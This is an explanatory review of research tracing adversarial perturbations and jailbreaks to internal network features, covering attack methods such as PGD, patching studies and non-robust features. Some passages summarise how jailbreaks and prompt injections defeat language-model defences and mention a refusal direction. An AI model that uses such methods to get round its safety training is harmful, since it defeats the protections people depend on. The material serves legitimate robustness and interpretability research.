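# Tracing adversarial examples and jailbreaks to a model's internal features

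## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what counts as a feature inside a network?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, though a person would still judge it as before. In the standard case, an attacker shifts the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier that had labeled it correctly gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Language models have a related weakness, the jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets the model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Much research on both problems covers only the model's inputs and outputs. In a smaller body of work, researchers look for the internal parts of the model that an attack changes, hoping to explain the failure and perhaps repair it.

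A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer uses its weights to compute a list of numbers, its activations, from the previous layer's list. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. To do this, it uses the gradient, which gives the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest. Most attacks on image models instead hold the weights constant and take the gradient with respect to the pixels.

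### Small changes within a budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with perturbations that averaged about 0.06 in size, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly, so the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size.

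The usual formal definition, here in the form that Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use, takes a classifier $f$ and an input $x$, and counts $x'$ as an adversarial example if

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne f(x).$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the norm budget, and $p$ determines how distance is measured. With $p=\infty$, the most common choice for images, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. With $p=2$, $\varepsilon$ limits the straight-line distance between the two images. A typical budget for $p=\infty$ is 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps.

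The budget stands in for human judgement. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that it rests on the assumption that changes this small never alter the true class. They concede that real attackers need not respect this limit, but a model that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail under looser conditions too. The budget also lets researchers measure and compare robustness.

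Why should such small changes matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a sum. Suppose a linear model computes its score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. The worst perturbation raises every input that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. If there are $n$ inputs and the average weight has size $m$, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. With weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, each input contributes only about 0.0003, but together they shift the score by

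$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

If the signs of the changes were random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the typical shift would be around 0.017. Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a real linear model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits.

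The sum applies only partly to deep networks, because they are not linear. Many are piecewise linear, meaning that the output is an exact weighted sum within a small region of input space, but the weights change from one region to the next. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* assumed that a network is close to linear between an image and its attacked version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the path between the two crosses many regions, more than a path in a random direction does. This rules out the strict version of the linear explanation. The sum still explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but not what a trained network is responding to when they do.

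### Finding the perturbation

For a deep network the worst direction changes along the way, so an attacker proceeds in steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right).$$

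Here $x^{t}$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss changes with each pixel value, and its sign gives the direction that increases the loss. Each step moves every value by $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ then moves any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to that limit. To force a particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead. Stevinson and colleagues take 50 steps, each a quarter of the budget $\varepsilon$, and restart five times.

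PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, but there is empirical evidence for trusting it. When Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. A much worse, isolated point could still exist, but an attacker who relies on gradients would struggle to find it.

The same paper treats defence as the mirror image of attack. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has done their worst within the budget:

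$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training runs PGD against the current model at each training step, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. In 2017 this gave 46 per cent accuracy under the strongest attacks tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. That was a record against so broad a set of attacks, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe robustness to small perturbations as a largely unsolved "toy" problem.

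### Transfer, and why defences need hostile testing

An attack transfers when a perturbation made against one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues found early on that examples made against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused 20.3 per cent errors in a separate network with layers of 100, while larger random noise caused none. The rates varied from 2 per cent between some pairs of models to 87 per cent between two linear classifiers. Attacks also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on their own model and use it on one they cannot inspect. Any theory of adversarial examples also has to explain transfer, since a weakness peculiar to one network has no obvious reason to appear in another.

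A defence may stop PGD without removing a single adversarial example, merely by making the gradient useless, for example by flattening it. An attacker who knows this can estimate the gradient by querying the model, or use a different loss. Carlini and colleagues therefore call for adaptive evaluation, in which testers assume the attacker knows how the defence works and design attacks specifically to break it. They borrow the principle from cryptography, where a system must stay secure even when everything except the key is public. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also notes that a defence does not increase robustness if it merely slows an attacker down, so that finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

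Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 published defences, including some whose inventors had tried to test them adaptively. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that the model reads. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A defence built on a theory of internal features has to pass the same kind of test before it counts as evidence for the theory.

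### Jailbreaks

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines a jailbreak in terms close to those for images. An attacker starts from a harmful request $P$ that the model $M$ would refuse and transforms it into another prompt $T(P)$. The attack succeeds if a judge decides that the reply fulfils the original request:

$$\text{Judge}\big(M(T(P)),\, P\big) = \text{true}.$$

This formula doesn't limit how much $T$ may change the prompt. Rando and colleagues explain that a norm budget made sense for images because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog changes the right answer, so an attack is interesting only if the image stays nearly the same. The budget has no natural counterpart for prompts, because a harmful reply is a failure whatever the prompt looked like.

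Text is also discrete. A word cannot be shifted slightly toward another word the way a pixel can be raised by 2/255, so gradient methods are much less effective. Human attackers have often done better than these methods. Nasr and colleagues held a public contest with more than 500 participants, who broke the defences in every scenario.

A jailbreak targets a behaviour, so there is no fixed correct answer to check the model's reply against. Researchers usually have another language model judge the reply, and Rando and colleagues warn that many such judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. This matters for work on a model's internals because a change that switches off refusal does not necessarily make the model produce a competent harmful answer.

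*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes even safety-trained models as still vulnerable to jailbreaks. Despite these differences, a language model converts words into lists of numbers at its first layer, and from there on researchers can examine its activations with much the same tools they use on an image model.

### Four meanings of "feature"

The literature uses the word "feature" for at least four things, and some apparent disagreements come from mixing them up.

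*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function $f$ that takes an input and returns a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a picture is. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average, meaning it correlates with the label. This definition doesn't refer to the inside of a network, so "input feature" is a clearer name. A *non-robust* feature is an input feature that predicts the label on ordinary data but can be flipped by a small perturbation.

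Other writers use "feature" to mean a unit, which is a single component of the network such as a neuron, a convolutional channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at every position in an image) or an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text). Units are easy to find and to switch off, but researchers at Anthropic (2023) point out that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Szegedy and colleagues had raised a similar doubt in 2013. They collected the images that most strongly activated single units, did the same for random combinations of units, and found the two kinds of collection equally coherent. They judged this by eye on a handful of examples, but the result helped to shift attention from units to combinations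 of them.

Such a combination is a direction. If a layer has $d$ units, its activations mark a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed recipe of so much of this unit and so much of that one. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store meaningful properties of the input in this way. In the notation of Stevinson and colleagues,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j(x)\, v_j,$$

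where $h(x)$ is the layer's activation vector, $v_j$ the direction for property $j$ (say, "this text is in French") and $a_j(x)$ how strongly that property is present. Two inputs that differ only in property $j$ should then have activations that differ only along $v_j$. The hypothesis also has a causal test: push the activations along $v_j$ and see whether the model behaves as if the property had changed. For many directions it does, which is better evidence than correlation alone. The "refusal direction" in language models is a feature in this sense. The formula also allows $M$ to exceed $d$. The directions then have to overlap (superposition), and activating one feature partly activates others (interference).

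The remaining sense comes from a method for finding directions when nobody knows in advance which properties to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a plain version:

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

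The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns the activations $h$ into a longer list $z$, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ rebuilds the activations as $\hat{h}$ by adding up one learned direction for each active entry. The first part of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the total size of the entries in $z$, with weight $\lambda$, so an entry stays active only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset its penalty. Each entry of $z$ is an SAE latent. Researchers read the inputs that activate a latent and name it if those inputs have something in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied this approach to language models, and many later papers call the latents "features". The latents are estimates, because they come from a separate network with its own reconstruction error, and the researcher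 chooses both the dictionary size and $\lambda$.

Some researchers now dispute the field's move away from neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread the classic evidence for tangled neurons, and that most neurons are legible without a second network. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is compatible with the cat-and-car neuron, because a neuron can fire for unrelated reasons and still contribute only one concept at a time.

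The activation of a unit, a direction or an SAE latent is a function of the input, so each is also an input feature in the broad sense of Ilyas and colleagues. But a pattern in the data may predict the label even if no part of a given network represents it. And a latent whose activation rises sharply under attack may be unrelated to the patterns that predict the label.

### Three accounts of the weakness

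Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks flip non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that do predict the label, and that attacks transfer because different models learn the same patterns. A second account treats an adversarial example as a bug, an accidental flaw in one trained model that an attacker can exploit without changing any predictive pattern. Nakkiran has constructed examples of this kind. Stevinson and colleagues attribute the weakness to interference between features. They argue that because features share dimensions, a perturbation can shift many of them at once in combinations that natural inputs never produce.

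## How is an attack traced to particular units, and what has this shown in image classifiers?

To trace an attack, researchers run the same model on a clean image and on its attacked version, then look for the units that account for the different outputs. The method that needs the least computation only compares the two sets of activations. Attribution also estimates how much each unit's change affected the output. Patching and ablation give the strongest evidence, because researchers change a unit and measure the effect.

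### Comparing activations

A comparison records each unit's activation on the clean image and on the attacked one, then subtracts one from the other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, call the size of this difference a neuron's sensitivity. Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich (2021), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles*, compare whole layers by reducing each layer's activations to a single number and drawing each image as a line through the layers. The layer where the attacked image's line splits sharply from the clean image's line is the one to inspect unit by unit.

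The trouble is that a large change need not matter to the output. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs with two units, A and B. It computes the score

$$s = 0.1A + 2B - 1.5$$

and answers "cat" if the score is positive.

| | Clean image | Attacked image | Image with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Score | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Answer | cat | dog | cat |

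Under attack, A changes by 4 and B by 0.6, so comparing the changes would suggest that A matters more. But A has a small weight, so its change lowers the score by only 0.4, while B's lowers it by 1.2. Restoring A to its clean value would bring the score to −0.2 and leave the answer as "dog", while restoring B instead would bring it to 0.6 and change the answer to "cat".

Researchers also need a run with random noise of the same size as the attack, shown in the last column. The noise changes A as much as the attack does, but the network still classifies the image as "cat". A reacts to any disturbance of the pixels, so without the noise run, its change would seem specific to the attack.

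### Attribution, patching and ablation

Attribution corrects for a unit's influence by multiplying its change by the gradient of the output. In the version that Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, use, unit $i$ gets the score

$$s_i = \sum_t \left(a_{it}^{\text{clean}} - a_{it}^{\text{corrupted}}\right) \frac{\partial r}{\partial a_{it}^{\text{corrupted}}},$$

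where $a_{it}$ is the unit's activation at position $t$ in the image and $r$ measures how good the output is. For the cat-and-dog network this gives 0.4 for A and 1.2 for B, which is exactly right because the score is a plain weighted sum.

In a real network, the gradient is reliable only near the point where it is measured. Suppose the network used $4\max(0, B-0.5)$ in place of $2B$. The clean score would still be 1.0, and the attacked score would be −1.4. At $B=0.4$ the gradient for B is zero, so attribution would assign B no effect, even though restoring B alone would bring back the answer "cat".

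Patching avoids this error because the researcher copies the real activation from one run into the other and runs the rest of the network from there. In restoration, the researcher puts a clean activation into the attacked run and checks whether the right answer returns. In injection, the researcher puts an attacked activation into the clean run and checks whether the error appears. A successful injection shows that the change in a unit is enough to cause the error, but not that the unit is necessary for the attack, since other units might produce the same error without it. Ablation, which sets a unit to zero or to its average, shows what the model uses the unit for on both clean and attacked images.

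*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) contains a simple example of activation patching in a vision transformer trained to count objects. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of tokens. When the researchers copied the activation of a second object into a run on an image with one object, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2, but only if they did this in an early layer. The result of patching therefore depends on the layer as well as the unit.

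Patching takes a lot of compute because every component needs its own run of the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that attribution is a first-order approximation of the same effect and needs much less. It is therefore sensible to shortlist units by attribution and then patch them on new images.

Singh and Krishna followed this procedure in a study of speckle, the grainy noise in radar images. Their model reconstructs hidden parts of a radar image, and speckle makes the reconstruction worse. They used synthetic scenes, so they knew what the right reconstruction was. In an early layer of 3,072 neurons, they restored 64 at a time to their clean values and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back on new scenes:

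- The 64 neurons with the highest attribution recovered 44.7 per cent.
- The 64 neurons whose activations had changed most recovered 29.1 per cent.
- Three random sets of 64 recovered between 0.2 and 5.1 per cent.

They had also found 36 neurons across the model that respond specifically to speckle and so seemed likely to be responsible. Restoring those neurons made the reconstruction slightly worse. To check whether just any large edit to the 64 best neurons would help, they inserted clean activations from a different scene, scaled to the same size. This made the reconstruction worse (−20.2 per cent), whereas activations from the right scene recovered 44.4 per cent.

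Speckle is not an attack, because it isn't optimised against the model. PGD follows the gradient, so it may concentrate its changes more in units that influence the output, and ranking units by how much they change may then be a better guide than it was here. But the experiment shows how far that ranking can differ from a ranking by effect, and many studies of attacked classifiers have only the ranking by change.

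### Detectors that fire for the wrong object

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) compared activations on a large scale in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*. They attacked each of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, once for each of the ten classes to which the models assigned the lowest probability. They made each perturbation against three convolutional networks at once (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) and kept it small by penalizing its size instead of setting a fixed limit.

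For every unit, they then collected the 1 per cent of real images and the 1 per cent of attacked images that activated it most. One unit late in VGG-16 responds to bird heads in real photographs. Among the attacked images, it fired for many kinds of objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds, but not for actual birds. Across units, the more specific the classes a unit preferred on real images, the more its response to attacked images followed the false label rather than what the picture showed.

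The activations of whole layers shifted in the same way. In the last convolutional layer, Dong and colleagues measured how far an attacked image lay from real images of its original class, relative to the usual distance between two real images of that class. The average ratio was 1.07 in AlexNet, 1.26 in VGG-16 and 1.34 in ResNet-18. The attacked images' distance to the target class fell to between 0.73 and 0.80 of the usual distance between the two classes.

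The evidence does not establish Dong and colleagues' conclusion that these units never truly detected objects, only image patches that tend to go with a class. An attack that makes a network label an image "bird" has to raise the evidence for "bird" somewhere, and a late-layer unit for bird heads is an obvious place. A real bird-head detector fooled by the attack would therefore look the same in this comparison. The comparison also cannot establish that the unit causes the false label.

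Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, asked what each part of a perturbation contributes. They divided attacked ImageNet images into small square regions, removed the perturbation from one region at a time, and measured the effect on two class scores. Let $d_{0,i}$ be the amount by which the true class's score rises when region $i$ is clean again, and $d_{t,i}$ the amount by which the target's score falls. The ratio

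$$r_i = \log_2\left(\frac{d_{t,i}}{d_{0,i}}\right)$$

then sorts the regions. Above 1, the perturbation mainly promotes the target class; below −1, it mainly suppresses the true class. In between, it does both.

In one attack that made a classifier label a badger as a computer, most regions of the image promoted the "computer" label. Suppressing the original label alone can be an inefficient way to attack. When Xu and colleagues confined a flatworm-to-knot attack to the part of the image that mattered most for "flatworm", the largest distortion in any region rose from 0.25 to 1.2. This single example fits their account, because the confined attack could no longer build up evidence for "knot" elsewhere in the image.

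They then looked for the same two effects inside ResNet-152, using a dataset in which people have marked colours, textures, parts and objects pixel by pixel. A unit counts as interpretable if the area where it fires overlaps well with marked concepts. Its sensitivity is the average change in that area under a PGD attack:

$$v(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert M_k(x) - M_k(x') \rVert_2\big],$$

where $M_k(x)$ is a map with a 1 wherever unit $k$ fires strongly and a 0 elsewhere. In most layers, the most sensitive units were more interpretable than randomly chosen ones ($p<0.05$), and the link was stronger in deep layers. When an attack turned a table lamp into a couch, late units for lamps weakened and late units for sofas grew stronger.

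Interpretable units might react more than random units to any disturbance, so the attack also needs to be compared with random noise. Xu and colleagues tried one intervention, masking sensitive units whose concept matched the target class. In preliminary results, this made the network more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images, which suggests that at least some of these units contribute to the error.

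*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) provides a better control by comparing PGD attacks that succeed with attacks that fail. Successful attacks lowered the activations of neurons important for the true class and raised those of neurons important for the wrong class. Failed attacks lowered the activations of all neurons. Both kinds of attack were optimised against the model, so the contrast suggests that successful attacks differ from failed ones more in raising the wrong class's neurons than in lowering the true class's. The perturbations themselves show a similar distinction. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes some that mask features of the original image and others that add features of a different class.

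### Injecting an attack into chosen channels

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, object that most earlier work on vulnerable neurons measured only how they react to an attack. Their own method is injection. They run a convolutional network (CNN) on a clean image and on its attacked version, then swap a chosen set of first-layer channels into the clean run:

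$$h^{\Phi} = m \odot h + (1-m) \odot h'.$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the clean and attacked activations, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the mask $m$ is 0 for the channels in the set $\Phi$ and 1 for the others. The rest of the network then processes the mixture.

On CIFAR-10, they attacked a ResNet-20 with 16 channels in its first layer, using Auto-PGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) at a budget of 8/255. They tried every possible set of channels. Attacking the worst single channel lowered accuracy by up to 19 per cent. Attacking the worst set of three lowered it by 98 per cent, even though the other 13 channels kept their clean activations, while most of the 560 possible sets of three had little effect. An EfficientNetV2 trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, lost more than 50 per cent of its accuracy to the worst sets of four channels out of 32.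 The contrast was much weaker in a small network that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, where serious damage required attacking almost half the channels.

Chance is a poor explanation for this result, even though the worst of 560 sets will always look extreme, because the ranking of channels stayed fairly stable as the sets grew. A more serious problem is that the three worst channels may do more harm simply because the injected change is bigger. Coppola and Lee found that the damaging channels tend to have larger weights, which also amplify whatever arrives from the pixels. The study compares the three channels with other channels, but not with random noise or with injections scaled to equal size, the control that Singh and Krishna used.

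### A few units or many?

Coppola and Lee got a more complicated result when they repeated the test on the same ResNet-20 with two other attacks. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's outputs. For both, accuracy collapsed only when they injected nearly all the channels, though the same sets of channels still had the largest effects on the class scores.

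A likely reason is that some attacks push an image further than others. Auto-PGD can use its whole budget to move an image well past the point where the label changes, so a fraction of the change is enough. When an attack stops just beyond that point, leaving out a few channels can undo it. If this is right, the 98 per cent figure partly reflects the attack's excess strength as well as a weak spot in the network.

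Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, studied the other end of the network, the last layer before the class scores. They also call their measure sensitivity, but it is not the same as that of Zhang and colleagues. They ask how small a change to a neuron's output would be enough to flip the label. For neuron $i$, true class $y$ and rival class $\hat{y}$ the answer is

$$\Delta(i,x) = \frac{l_y - l_{\hat{y}}}{W_{i,\hat{y}} - W_{i,y}},$$

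the true class's lead in score divided by how strongly the neuron favours the rival. They then searched for perturbations that would produce the output the network would give if only that one neuron had changed.

In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, attacks targeting the single most sensitive neuron succeeded on 34.1 per cent of images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Trying the top 16 neurons one after another succeeded on 99.9 per cent, the same as full PGD. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, targeting one neuron succeeded on 98.1 per cent of images at half that budget. Although each attack targets one neuron, the perturbation passes through the whole network and changes other neurons too.

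Suri and Evans had hoped that pruning neurons would make a network more robust, but no amount of pruning did so while keeping the network accurate. Pruning should have helped if a few weak neurons were the cause of the vulnerability. Removing the most sensitive 20 per cent of neurons lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, barely changed either.

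A small set of units can also be enough to recognise an attack. Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve*, selected 20 to 40 neurons per class in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Under an attack that alters a few influential pixels, the activations of these neurons moved toward the typical pattern of the target class, while randomly chosen neurons did not separate attacked images from clean ones. The result identifies neurons where the attack is easy to detect, but it does not show which neurons cause the misclassification.

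These studies disagree less than they appear to. A small group of units can carry enough of a strong attack to change the label, but an attacker can choose among many such groups, and some consist of units that the classifier needs. The studies are also hard to compare because they examined different layers. Coppola and Lee tested only first layers, where channels respond to simple patterns. In *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ranked neurons near the output, as Suri and Evans did, because these are easier to interpret and affect the prediction more directly. Rankings from first layers and rankings from layers near the output can't confirm or refute each other.

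### Do SAE latents carry the attack?

Neurons and channels may be the wrong units to examine if a network stores its features as directions. In an appendix they call preliminary, Stevinson and colleagues studied attacked images through SAE latents. The model was a version of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and can classify a picture by choosing the description that fits it best. Its image encoder has 12 layers with 768 activations each, and publicly available SAEs rewrite these as 49,152 latents. The researchers compared 10,000 pairs of clean and successfully attacked images, with an attack budget of 0.02 (about 5/255).

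An SAE trained on ordinary images might not reconstruct the part of the activations that causes the error in an attack, and its latents would then be useless for tracing that error. To check, Stevinson and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. The table gives the share of images that the model still classified correctly.

| Input | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
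|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean, through the SAE | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Attacked | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attacked, through the SAE | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Random noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Random noise, through the SAE | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

In the first three of these layers, the SAE's reconstruction keeps nearly all of the model's normal behaviour and nearly all of the attack's effect, so the latents reproduce whatever fools the model. At layer 11, the reconstruction corrects the model's classification of 11 per cent of the attacked images but causes errors on 14 per cent of the clean ones, which looks more like poor reconstruction than a filter for attacks.

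This check makes it reasonable to search for the attack among the latents, but it does not identify which of them matter. The appendix then compares how many latents are active and how much the active sets overlap, with random noise as a control, and presents the plots as leads for further work. Because these are again only comparisons of activations, finding the latents responsible would require patching them one at a time or in small groups.

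### What changes when training makes a model more robust?

If an attack works through certain units or latents, training that makes a model more resistant should change how they behave. Dong and colleagues found such a change after retraining their three networks on attacked images, with an extra penalty on the distance between the clean and attacked activations in the last convolutional layer. Late units in the retrained VGG-16 responded to similar content in clean and attacked images. Attacked images also stayed about as close to their own class as clean ones did, with ratios of 0.98 to 0.99.

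The penalty directly encourages much of this, so the result partly follows from the training method. The penalty also did not make the networks strongly robust. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 0.02 to 46.42 per cent on the stored attacks, which Dong and colleagues had made against the original networks, but the retrained network scored only 3.63 per cent under a one-step attack with a budget of 5/255. Zhang and colleagues report a related effect, that established methods of adversarial training make neurons less sensitive to attacks.

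Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. They use "adversarial" loosely, because they fine-tuned a vision transformer on images with Gaussian blur or noise rather than on perturbations optimised to fool it. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9 to 75.3 per cent but barely improved accuracy on noisy images. Fine-tuning on noise also barely improved accuracy on blurred images.

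To see what fine-tuning had changed inside the model, Gao and colleagues applied the final classifier to the activations of earlier layers. Among images where the right class appeared at some layer, it appeared at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned models. They also trained SAEs on the second-to-last layer and measured how similar each image's latents were to those of its blurred copy. The distribution of similarities was almost identical in the original and blur-tuned models, so they suggest that the gain in robustness may not depend on fundamentally different representations.

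That conclusion is tentative because a similarity score over all the latents could miss a change in the few that matter, just as ranking neurons by how much they changed missed some of the best ones for repairing speckle. The SAEs also cover only one layer, while the gain in the correct class's probability appeared in the middle and later layers. And blur isn't designed to exploit a model's weaknesses as PGD is, so the study doesn't contradict Dong and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues. A direct test would repeat the SAE measurement on a vision transformer trained against PGD, then patch the latents that differ.

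## Do perturbations exploit patterns that really predict the label?

Tracing an attack to certain channels or neurons shows where the error arises, but not what those parts were responding to. They may have learned a faint pattern in the pixels that really distinguishes cats from dogs, or they may have a flaw that ordinary photographs never trigger. To find out which, Ilyas and colleagues edited training images so that only certain patterns predicted the labels, trained new networks on the edited images, and tested those networks on ordinary photographs.

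### A hundred weak clues

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already built a small mathematical model of how a pattern can be both predictive and fragile. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and each input consists of 101 numbers. The first number equals the label 95 per cent of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other 100 are weak clues, each with a normal distribution of mean $0.2y$ and variance 1. (The model allows other values, but these make the arithmetic easy.)

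A single weak clue has the same sign as the label only about 58 per cent of the time. The average of all 100 also has mean $0.2y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so its sign is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2}{0.1}\right) = \Phi(2) \approx 97.7\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average is therefore a better guide than the first number.

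Now an attacker shifts every number by 0.4 against the label. The average moves from $0.2y$ to $-0.2y$, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(-2) \approx 2.3$ per cent. No single clue looks unusual, because 0.4 is small compared with its ordinary variation. The sign of the first number still predicts the label as well as before, since moving it from 1 to 0.6 doesn't change its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off applies to every classifier on such data. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction $\delta$ of clean inputs, its accuracy under the attack is at most $19\delta$, so one that is 99 per cent accurate on clean inputs is at most 19 per cent accurate under the attack. More training data doesn't raise this limit. Adversarial training can produce a classifier that ignores the weak clues and scores 95 per cent with or without the attack. The model also explains why attacks transfer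 between classifiers. The attacker needs to know only which way the clues point, so the same shift fools every classifier that relies on them.

### Useful, robustly useful and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues turned this into general definitions. With each feature $f$ scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the condition for a useful feature is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

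It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ from the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature meets only the first condition. In the example with 101 numbers, the two quantities are as follows.

| Feature | Correlation with the label | Correlation under attack |
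|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| One weak clue | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Average of the 100 weak clues | 0.89 | −0.89 |

Ordinary training favors a feature based only on its value in the middle column, where the first number and the average are almost equal. It gives no advantage to the one that survives an attack.

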